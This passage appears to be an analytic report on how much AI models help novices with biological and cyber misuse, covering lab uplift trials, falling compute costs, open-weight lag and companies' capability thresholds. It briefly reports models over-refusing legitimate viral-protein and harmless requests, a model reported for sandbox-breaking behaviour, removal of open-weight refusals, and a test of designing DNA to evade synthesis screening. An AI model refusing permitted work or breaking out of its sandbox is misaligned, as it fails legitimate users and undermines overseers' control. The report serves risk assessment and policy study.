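people in each group. The two numbers in the first bracket come from the significance level and the 80 percent chance. The result is about 317 people per group, roughly four times as many as Active Site had. The more lenient one-sided test that Hong and colleagues used would need about 250.

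The trial's researchers calculated that if AI had raised completion to about 12 percent, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of finding a significant difference. Even at 17.5 percent, it would have missed the effect about one time in four.

The trial does rule out a very large effect. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the true completion rate with AI extends only to about 13 percent. At least six in seven novices would still have failed under these conditions with the models of mid-2025. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict the result. Their median forecast for the AI group was 27 percent. Virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off, with a median of 40 percent.

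Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison, but it makes better use of the data. A modest benefit from AI is the most likely explanation.

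A modest benefit could still matter for misuse. If 1,000 people wanted to do this work for malicious purposes, raising the completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent would mean 66 more of them could do it. But finishing the core tasks is much easier than making a weapon. Active Site supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some of the work and didn't ask anyone to combine the tasks into one continuous project.

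### Wrong advice as well as unskilled hands

Transcripts of the participants' conversations with AI suggest another explanation for the result, which many people took as proof that AI can't replace practical skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study by SecureBio and RAND, looked at the DNA task, where participants had to choose the right pieces from a list before they assembled anything, a step done entirely on a computer.

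According to their notebooks, 29 people in the AI group used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. Of these, 12 completed the task, a success rate of 41 percent at the handwork. The original analysis instead counted all 56 people who had requested the right pieces, which implied a success rate of 21 percent and made the handwork look like the main obstacle. Many of those 56 had also requested wrong pieces and then used those.

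If AI had given correct advice to all 60 people who requested materials, and 41 percent of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task, roughly double the actual number. This estimate is probably too high, because people who got the right answer from a chatbot may also have been better in the laboratory. But developers can fix wrong advice much more easily than poor laboratory technique, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back.

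### Novices working on a computer

AI made a much larger difference in a study by SecureBio and the AI company Scale AI, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The 57 participants were novices, defined as people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They worked on difficult questions and programming tasks from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, each worked under just one of these conditions.

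Overall accuracy rose from about 5 percent with the internet alone to over 17 percent with AI. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure compares odds. Accuracy itself rose about three and a half times. Novices with AI even outscored experts on three of the four sets with an expert comparison, including these two:

| Set of questions | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts, no AI |
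|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5% | 28% | 22% |
| Human pathogens | 10% | 41% | 31% |

Experts still outscored novices on molecular biology, 33 percent to 25. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, so the comparison may overstate the novices' ability relative to the experts'.

The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On the molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49 percent on its own, about twice as much as novices with AI. Novices may have overruled correct answers or asked the wrong questions. The models' safeguards made little difference, since about 90 percent of participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with them.

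AI didn't help on one set, a long virology problem, where novices scored 53 percent with it and 58 percent without. Everyone in that part of the study had received the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the step where AI would have helped most, searching for the paper.

### Why the two studies differ

Participants in both studies could use OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so different models can't explain the gap, but the studies measured different things. A task on a computer is complete once the answer is correct, while a novice in a laboratory still has to carry out the work over several days, and one early mistake can spoil everything that follows. AI can therefore more than triple the number of correct answers while adding much less to the number of finished experiments.

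In the Active Site trial, AI helped most with growing cells, which depends heavily on manual technique, and not at all with completing the DNA task, which requires a computer analysis that the models often got wrong. How accurate the models were on a particular task mattered as much as whether the task was physical.

A smaller experiment also suggests that AI gives novices some help with practical skill. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, December 2025) reports a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no laboratory experience. Three of the five with OpenAI's o1 model completed a common three-day procedure at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would arise by chance about a quarter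 of the time. The researchers' observations are more useful than this result. An earlier version of the AI system repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on machines that had none, and o1's long answers slowed people down.

According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. The institute also found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. That doesn't by itself show that AI improved their chances, since five of Active Site's novices finished the core tasks without it.

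### Trials with 2026 models

No published trial seems to have tested novices in a physical laboratory with the models of 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that the AI company Reflection ran before releasing its model Beam. Novices planned on paper how to reconstruct a virus, with help from either Beam or Kimi K3, an existing model. The company concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The evidence doesn't support this, because the sample was small, one participant's result was far from the others, and comparing two AI models can't show how people would have done without AI. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

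Such trials are slow. The Active Site trial took a team of four over a year and cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. A METR researcher helped run the trial. Four new frontier models came out during that time.

After learning the result, the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey expected 7 percent of novices with AI to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11 percent in 2030. They could not have known how good the models of late 2026 would be. They treated skill as only one of several limits on harm. If a repeat found that 25 percent succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 would roughly double, from 0.3 to 0.7 percent.

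### Paying someone else to do the handwork

People who lack the skills to do an experiment may be able to pay a laboratory to run it. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that in March 2026 Ginkgo Bioworks opened a service that runs researchers' experiments in automated laboratories, from $39 a run. OpenAI's GPT-5 had already designed 36,000 experiments for Ginkgo's robots. It once specified a negative amount of water, and Ginkgo's technicians had to work around the mistake.

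Automation is not yet close to replacing a skilled biologist. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) finds that it has not produced the transformation some people expected. *LabApprentice* (2026) cites a test in which AI agents sent 607 protocols to an automated chemistry laboratory, and experts judged only a quarter of them executable. Research also requires deciding what to try next. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave agents the records of 20 real research decisions and asked them to choose the next step. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 41 percent of the criteria, although one-sentence hints showed that agents often had the knowledge they needed but had failed to use it.

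With a perfect automated laboratory, customers would no longer need the skill, but they would need the cooperation of a company that can check who is ordering and what the experiment would produce. By contrast, users can remove an open-weight model's refusals on their own. How well the company checks worked would depend on whether every such company applied them. Robots that people can buy and run privately would be a greater concern, because nobody else would see the order.

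### Students, small laboratories and vaccines

Legitimate users can benefit from AI help even when it leaves them far from producing a virus, because a student who gets two steps further has learned something. A misuser who fails at the last step has nothing to use. In hacking, by contrast, a beginner can use an agent's result without learning anything. But students usually have a teacher, so AI adds less for them than for someone who has to work alone and in secret. Active Site deliberately tested people without human help, so its results apply more to people working alone than to students with a teacher.

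The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training may gain more from AI than novices because they can ask precise questions and recognise bad answers. Most such people work in ordinary research. AAMC's *Medical school lab scientists get a new partner* describes researchers who use AI agents to search past experiments and design new ones. A $39 experiment may be worth more to a small laboratory without its own robots than to a large company. Trained people with malicious intent are rare, but they would have the same advantage over novices, and trials of novices leave them out.

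Vaccine researchers could benefit from AI that operates specialist design software for them. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* and found that many chose a suitable program for a given function around 80 percent of the time. They were less reliable at running the programs. The leading hosted models also refused many requests, especially those involving viral proteins, which many vaccine researchers study.

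When design gets faster, laboratory work becomes the bottleneck for these researchers too. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that AI can help even non-experts design proteins on a computer, but that testing them still takes weeks. A vaccine must then go through clinical trials and large-scale manufacturing before it protects anyone, and better advice for novices doesn't shorten either step.

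## Falling compute costs and the head start they leave defenders

The developers who spend the most on training usually reach a capability first, and everyone else has to wait until it gets cheaper. If the capability is dangerous, this delay may give defenders time to prepare vaccines and other defences that take a long time to develop. These do more good if they are ready before many misusers have the capability. How long defenders have depends on how fast compute costs fall and on whether somebody gives the capability away.

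### Who reaches a capability first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, extend Tucker and colleagues' model from data to money. A developer who spends i dollars on training gets b = f_h(i) operations, where f_h depends on how cheap the hardware is. These operations produce a model with performance p = f_a(b), where f_a depends on how good the algorithms are. Therefore

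p = f_a(f_h(i)),

and the same money buys better performance whenever hardware or algorithms improve. Between 2006 and 2021, the number of operations a dollar could buy on AI processors doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months. Training a system to classify images with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

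Pilz and colleagues imagine three kinds of developer. Large investors spend heavily to build the best models. Secondary actors, such as companies that want AI tools for their own products, spend less and don't try to lead. Individuals and academic groups have very little to spend. A model gains "Capability X" once its performance passes a certain level, and the three developers reach that level in turn.

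In a hypothetical example, three actors have budgets of $100 million, $1 million and $10,000, a model with Capability X would cost $600 million today, and that cost falls to a sixth of its level each year.

| Years from now | Cost of a model with Capability X | Who can newly afford it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $600 million | Nobody |
| 1 | $100 million | The large investor |
| 3.6 | $1 million | The secondary actor |
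| 6.1 | $10,000 | The individual |

Pilz and colleagues call the time between the first discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible people the "critical period". If one developer spends r times as much as another and costs fall by a factor of g each year, the first developer is ln r / ln g years ahead. For example, a developer that spends 100 times as much is about 2.6 years ahead if costs fall by a factor of 6 each year.

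By the time the secondary actor reaches Capability X, the large investor's $100 million buys training that would have cost $60 billion at the start. Heim and Pilz point out in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that the large investor may by then have found an even more dangerous Capability Y. Wider access therefore doesn't by itself remove the large investor's advantage, but faster progress shortens the critical period. If costs fell twentyfold a year instead of sixfold, the large investor would be only 1.5 years ahead.

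In the model, budgets stay constant, everyone benefits equally from new methods and developers can only use models they have trained themselves. The first two assumptions probably understate the leaders' advantage. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4, which it released in 2023. If the cost of training an equivalent model falls sixfold a year, this increase in spending would have extended OpenAI's lead over a developer with $1 million from ten months to 2.6 years.

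Leaders also keep their best methods secret. Anthropic let outside evaluators see internal evidence for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of what the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

### When a better model stops helping

A leading developer can lose its advantage when performance reaches a ceiling, because it can no longer improve while others continue to catch up. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now hardly improves accuracy.

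Voice cloning seems to be near such a ceiling. In Lavan and colleagues' experiment, listeners judged clones to be human almost as often as real voices. A company with a far more expensive model could make a slightly better clone, but that wouldn't protect a parent who is already fooled by a cheap clone. The parent needs a different kind of defence, such as a code word.

A better model can find software flaws that a weaker one misses. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, if attackers and defenders each find 50 of a program's 100 flaws, attackers can expect to find 25 that defenders missed. If defenders have a newer model that finds 90, that number falls to five. Defenders would benefit even from reaching the ceiling, because once they have found and fixed all 100 flaws, attackers have nothing left to exploit. Large investors can also afford to run many more copies of a model, which helps them search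 a lot of software even if everyone's models are equally good.

A head start seems to help defenders less in biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a weaker one. Large investors also may not reach every biological capability first, because some specialised models need little compute. The protein predictor AlphaFold took about 10^20 operations to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. For such cases, Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling laboratory equipment and screening DNA orders, which can work regardless of whose model is better.

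### How fast costs are falling

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They assume that a model's capability is

C = k × ln F + b,

where F is the compute used to train it, k is how much extra compute helps and b is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

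This estimate is very uncertain. The three families of Meta models gave central estimates of 4, 5 and 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no improvement) to 50. Ho and colleagues also assume that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, an assumption they didn't have enough data to test.

If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold a year, a $100 million training run would cost $1 million after about 2.6 years (ln 100 / ln 6). Cheaper hardware would shorten this a little. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reports that operations per dollar improve about 1.3 times a year, and gives an older estimate of threefold a year for algorithms.

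| Yearly fall in cost | $100 million run costs $1 million after | $100 million run costs $10,000 after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times (older estimate, algorithms only) | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 6 times (algorithms only) | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 7.8 times (6 times, plus cheaper hardware) | 2.2 years | 4.5 years |
| 20 times (highest of the three families) | 1.5 years | 3.1 years |

These figures cover only the final training run. A developer also has to pay for staff, data and failed experiments, so catching up costs more than the amounts in the table.

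A starting cost of $100 million is realistic. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new records. At $3 an hour for a processor that does 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10^26 operations would cost about $200 million.

The figure comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a post by Anthropic's chief science officer. The post also shows a weakness in the model Pilz and colleagues use. They give a language model's error in predicting text (its loss) as an example of performance. But three successive versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly the same loss after pretraining scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks,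 can add capabilities that pretraining loss doesn't measure. A follower could therefore reach Capability X without matching the leader's pretraining.

Using a model is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance on tests falls five- to tenfold a year. The hacker who broke into more than 100 companies in autumn 2026 paid about $50 for each successful break-in. If that price fell at the same rate, a similar break-in would cost $5 to $10 a year later.

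### How far behind the followers are

Most misusers will never train a large model, so the cost of training is a poor guide to when they will get a capability. They can use an open-weight model that somebody else paid to train. Its developer may also have saved money through distillation, training it on the outputs of another model whose developer had already paid for part of the work. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because distillation makes it harder to tell how much compute a capability requires.

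Followers sometimes catch up with much less compute than the sixfold rate would suggest. In data from Epoch AI, a research organisation, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's open-weight model R1 scored about the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier, with an estimated eighth of the training compute. At sixfold a year, three months of progress would have cut the compute needed by only a little over a third. Distillation could explain part of the difference, but so could better methods or errors in the estimates.

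*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) measured the lag in general capability. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* give separate figures for hacking.

| Models compared with the leaders | Measured by | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight, general capability, January to May 2026 | Edwards and Emberson | 4 months |
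| Open-weight, hacking, most of 2025 | AISI | 6 to 10 months |
| Open-weight, hacking, mid-2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Open-weight, hacking, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |
| Chinese models, general capability, since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average |
| Models that run on one gaming processor, August 2025 | Epoch AI | 6 to 12 months |

It isn't clear that the lag in hacking is still shrinking. AISI's figures fell between 2025 and mid-2026, but Epoch AI's later figure is at the upper end of AISI's newer range. The two organisations used different tests and models, so a small difference means little. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged in July that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

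The last row differs most from the cost calculation. If training costs fall sixfold a year, someone with $2,500 would have to wait almost six years to train a model that costs $100 million today. But Epoch AI found that a gaming processor costing about $2,500 could already run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautions that developers often tune small models for particular tests, so the lag in real use may be longer.

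Models from developers who trail the leaders can also be much cheaper to use. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out five months later.

The leaders are further ahead than these comparisons suggest, because they don't release everything they have. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post, describes three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. This lead helps outside defenders only if Anthropic uses the model on their behalf or lets them use it.

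Leading developers could also slow down. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits, based partly on pretraining loss, that labs would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. This would postpone the next dangerous capability. But followers could keep catching up during the delay, so once a leading developer reached that capability, defenders might have less time before others did. Pilz and colleagues think a pause is likely to work only while few developers have the capability in question.

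### Early access for defenders

AISI says the lag of open-weight models gives defenders who can use the best closed models time to prepare. Anthropic has tried to use this time by giving some defenders access first. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026) reports that the company began sharing a preview of Claude Mythos in April 2026 and that the preview reached about 150 organisations.

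In June, Anthropic released the next version as two products with the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was available to everyone, but its safeguards passed questions on some topics to a weaker model. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions and sometimes affected harmless requests. Mythos 5 had some of these safeguards removed. Anthropic worked with the US government to give it to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers through a programme called Project Glasswing.

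Anthropic has since widened access. By November, organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that the public version, Fable 5.2, blocked 55 percent fewer requests in early tests, while Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as before.

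OpenAI has a similar programme that gives vetted defenders the less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Since both companies also sell these models to the public, vetted defenders now gain mainly from fewer refusals. Only the Mythos preview gave them a clear head start, which lasted about two months until Fable 5 came out.

Defenders have used the early access to find software flaws. Anthropic says its models helped defenders secure critical software, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes a spike in disclosed flaws after Claude Mythos appeared.

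Fixing the flaws and installing the fixes can use up most of the head start. Suppose an open-weight model will match the leading model in six months. If defenders get access to the leading model immediately and take two months to find and fix the flaws, and users take three months to install the fixes, the fixes are in place a month before attackers get an equally good model. If defenders get access two months late, the fixes are in place a month after. A lag of 4 to 7 months would have ended the head start from the Mythos preview between August and November 2026. But AISI cautions that its measurements don't predict how soon open-weight models will match the preview's large jump in hacking ability.

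Attackers may not need an equally good model, because a published fix can reveal the flaw. Epoch AI reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. An attacker with a weaker model can therefore exploit some of the flaws a stronger model found, unless the software's maker delivers each fix to users almost as soon as it becomes public.

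### Defenders without access

One objection to restricted access is that it leaves out small organisations and much of the world. Anthropic's first choices for access were sensible if the aim was to protect as many people as possible, since a browser maker that fixes a flaw protects everyone who installs the update, in any country. But such fixes don't help a hospital with a badly configured network or a shop with a custom website. Criminals may also turn to those left out if the best-protected targets become harder to attack.

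Defenders outside the United States have the additional problem of needing permission from an American company, which worked with the American government when it gave the first defenders Mythos 5. A government that doubts it will get access, or doesn't want to depend on that access, may prefer an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw. But attackers can download that model on the same day, so these defenders get no head start.

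Open-weight models can be useful for defence. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster. A hospital needs longer to change its tactics than a ransomware gang, which can do so in a week. On this view, giving both sides the same model at the same time favours the attacker, at least where defenders are slow.

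Vetting more organisations would reduce the unfairness, but it would also give criminals more places to steal a login. A company that hosts its model can close a stolen account, but it could not take back stolen model weights, and their theft would end the defenders' head start.

Governments can also help by monitoring both the leading closed models, which begin defenders' head start, and the open-weight models that end it by catching up. According to The Next Web, a new voluntary White House framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of certain closed models but reportedly doesn't yet cover open-weight ones. Reviews of the leading models can warn defenders what is coming, but defenders also need regular tests of open-weight models to know how much time they have left.

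## Which users the AI companies' misuse thresholds are written for

Several large AI companies have published safety frameworks that set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the companies have committed to stronger safeguards. A misuse threshold describes what a model would let somebody do, so its meaning depends heavily on who that person is and what they could have done without the model.

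### The people in the definitions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, has two capability levels. OpenAI won't release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and at "Critical" it requires safeguards even during development. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the High threshold for biology and chemistry. A model reaches it if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what they could get from unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background.

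Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, from a pool of perhaps hundreds, to develop a novel weapon.

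Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes its users by their means instead of their education.

| Threshold | Assumed user | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry (High) | A "novice" with a basic technical background | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, hacking (High) | Nobody in particular | Existing bottlenecks |
| Anthropic, known weapons (CB-1) | People with a basic technical background | No stated baseline |
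| Anthropic, novel weapons (CB-2) | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | The best AI models of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | "Low to medium resourced actors" | A world without generative AI |
| Google DeepMind, hacking | Nobody in particular | A world without generative AI |

None of these thresholds is written specifically for states or for people with no scientific education. Leaving out laypeople is cautious, because a model will probably be able to help a biology student before it can help a layperson. But it also means no threshold marks the later point at which a model can help laypeople too.

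The definitions don't specify how many people a model has to help. The forum post criticizes OpenAI's threshold because it could mean enabling 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. Among one year's American biology graduates, that would be about 13 people or more than 130,000.

None of these thresholds sets a figure for an attack's cost, duration or data requirements. Money appears only in the descriptions of users. The companies do include cost in other thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research covers models that could replace its researchers at competitive costs, within a factor of five, and Google DeepMind has a similar condition. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, were up to 30 percent faster than the previous versions and cheaper to use. Someone misusing such a model on a fixed budget gets more from it, but neither change alone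 would make the model cross the CB-1 threshold.

OpenAI's hacking threshold comes closest to covering falling costs. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The campaign that broke into more than 100 companies for about $50 each is the kind of operation this describes, whether or not the person behind it was a beginner. Anthropic's policy has no hacking threshold, although the company tests its models for hacking and restricts what Fable will do.

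The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary way to comply with part of the EU's AI Act, is more direct. Signatories must assess the risks of attacks with weapons of mass destruction and of large-scale cyberattacks, and the code's description of each risk includes significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors. But signatories define their own risk levels. OpenAI (2026) explained in May how its practices align with the code and with Californian law. Those practices are still based on its Preparedness Framework, so the company's own definition of a novice still matters under the European rules.

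### Who takes the tests

In the system cards they publish alongside new models, developers report how they applied their thresholds. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes three automated tests for CB-1. The model takes these tests without a human user, so its score is a proxy for what a person with a science degree could do with its help.

On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On virology questions that include images, it scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.22. In the third test, the model had to design DNA that gets past screening by companies that make DNA to order, and it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic plans to drop this test because it doubts that the scores indicate whether the designs would work.

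These scores didn't really decide the result. Anthropic writes that it is hard to be fully confident whether the model has crossed CB-1, and treats it as if it had because it already did so for less capable models. This is sensible, because if the safeguards are in place anyway, wrongly assuming that the model has crossed the threshold does little harm to safety. But that assumption also removes much of the reason to find out how many low-skilled people the model would help. A company that has already made it is unlikely to pay for a trial as slow and expensive as Active Site's, even though RAND has called on developers to report uplift. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, notes that Anthropic now concentrates on whether models can replace or speed up experts.

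To answer that question, Anthropic had human specialists try to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists rated it equal to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. With so few raters, the ratings could easily depend as much on who was on the panel as on which model was tested.

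Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached the CB-2 threshold, mainly because it produced few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and often made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Its plans were optimistic, and it revised them only when somebody objected. Users who didn't know how to challenge it missed more of its errors and carried them into their later work.

That last observation is probably better evidence about novices than the automated scores are. An unreliable model holds back beginners more than trained people. Developers are trying to make models more reliable, since honest users want a model that admits when it is guessing. When they succeed, beginners should gain most, but the current tests for CB-1 might not show it because no beginners take them.

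In another exercise with Mythos 5.1, biologists with PhDs had 16 hours and the help of AI specialists to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Teams with a specialist in plant disease did slightly better, but graders couldn't reliably tell their work from that of general microbiologists. This is some evidence that AI narrows the gap between scientists in neighbouring fields, though there were only five teams and all the participants already knew a lot of biology.

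### A threshold without a number

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from the November card. Graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their submissions without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. At eight hours a day, 15 days is 7.5 times the 16 hours participants had. However, no submission has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

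The estimate of working days is a rough measure of how much less expert time is required, but it isn't tied to any threshold. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 hasn't reached CB-2 but wants to know what higher number would have changed the answer. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it can't yet specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has reached a threshold.

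Without a numerical threshold, companies have to use judgement, and this has been getting harder. In June, Anthropic called its decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among recent changes to its policy, so decisions from different months may not all use the same definition.

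OpenAI has also had to decide under uncertainty. GPT-5.4 Thinking, from March, was its first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in hacking, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). Five months later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which it had not yet released. Testing a model without a novice is easier to defend for hacking than for biology, because an agent that can carry out a whole attack needs very little from its user.

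The companies make these decisions themselves. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal group reviews the evidence on capabilities and safeguards, then advises the company's leadership. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer approve the risk reports. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes most of the latest changes to that framework but finds that it still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

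There is little evidence from real misuse to test whether the thresholds assume the right users. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that the people Anthropic blocked in one publicised case were scientists. They resemble the trained team in CB-2 more than the beginner in CB-1. This doesn't show that beginners are harmless, because scientists use AI for biology far more than other people do, and their questions may be easier to recognise as dangerous.

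### Small steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the concept of marginal risk, the risk a technology adds beyond that of existing tools, into a method for assessing open-weight models. The assessor first identifies a specific threat, then works out how large the risk would be without these models and how well existing defences deal with it. Next, the assessor looks for evidence that the models add to the risk, considers how easily defenders could respond to the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

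Assessing the risk a model adds helps correct for demonstrations in which a chatbot produces alarming information that is also available in library books. Kapoor and colleagues found that most of the research they reviewed had not established how much risk open-weight models added. They considered the added risk low for automated discovery of software flaws but considerable for fake sexual images.

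Comparing each release with existing tools can miss a large cumulative increase in risk when those tools include the previous release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 percent of novices could complete some dangerous task with the tools of 2021, and that each new model raises this by 2 percentage points. After ten models, 25 percent can do it, even though each assessor correctly found that the latest model added only 2 points.

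In practice, assessors might not even have detected a 2-point rise. By the formula used earlier for the Active Site trial, they would need about 2,200 people in each group to detect a rise from 5 to 7 percent, but only about 46 to detect a rise from 5 to 25 percent. They could therefore run ten trials of ordinary size and find no significant effect in any of them, while the share of novices able to do the task grew fivefold. Mowshowitz has raised the same worry, and OpenAI's researchers raised it about successive open-weight releases when they tested gpt-oss.

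A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's 2021 baseline or Google DeepMind's world without generative AI, avoids this problem because the total stays visible. But an assessor who uses one counts harm that would happen anyway as the newest model's effect. In the example, an assessor using the 2021 baseline would attribute 20 points to the tenth model. Withholding that model would prevent only 2 of those points, because 23 percent of novices could still do the task with the ninth, and it would deny the new model to every legitimate user.

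I think both sides are right, because they are answering different questions. The decision to withhold a particular model depends on the marginal risk, meaning the harm that withholding it would prevent, while the amount society should spend on vaccines, screening and other defences depends on the total risk. A framework that reports only one of these will mislead people who are making the other decision.

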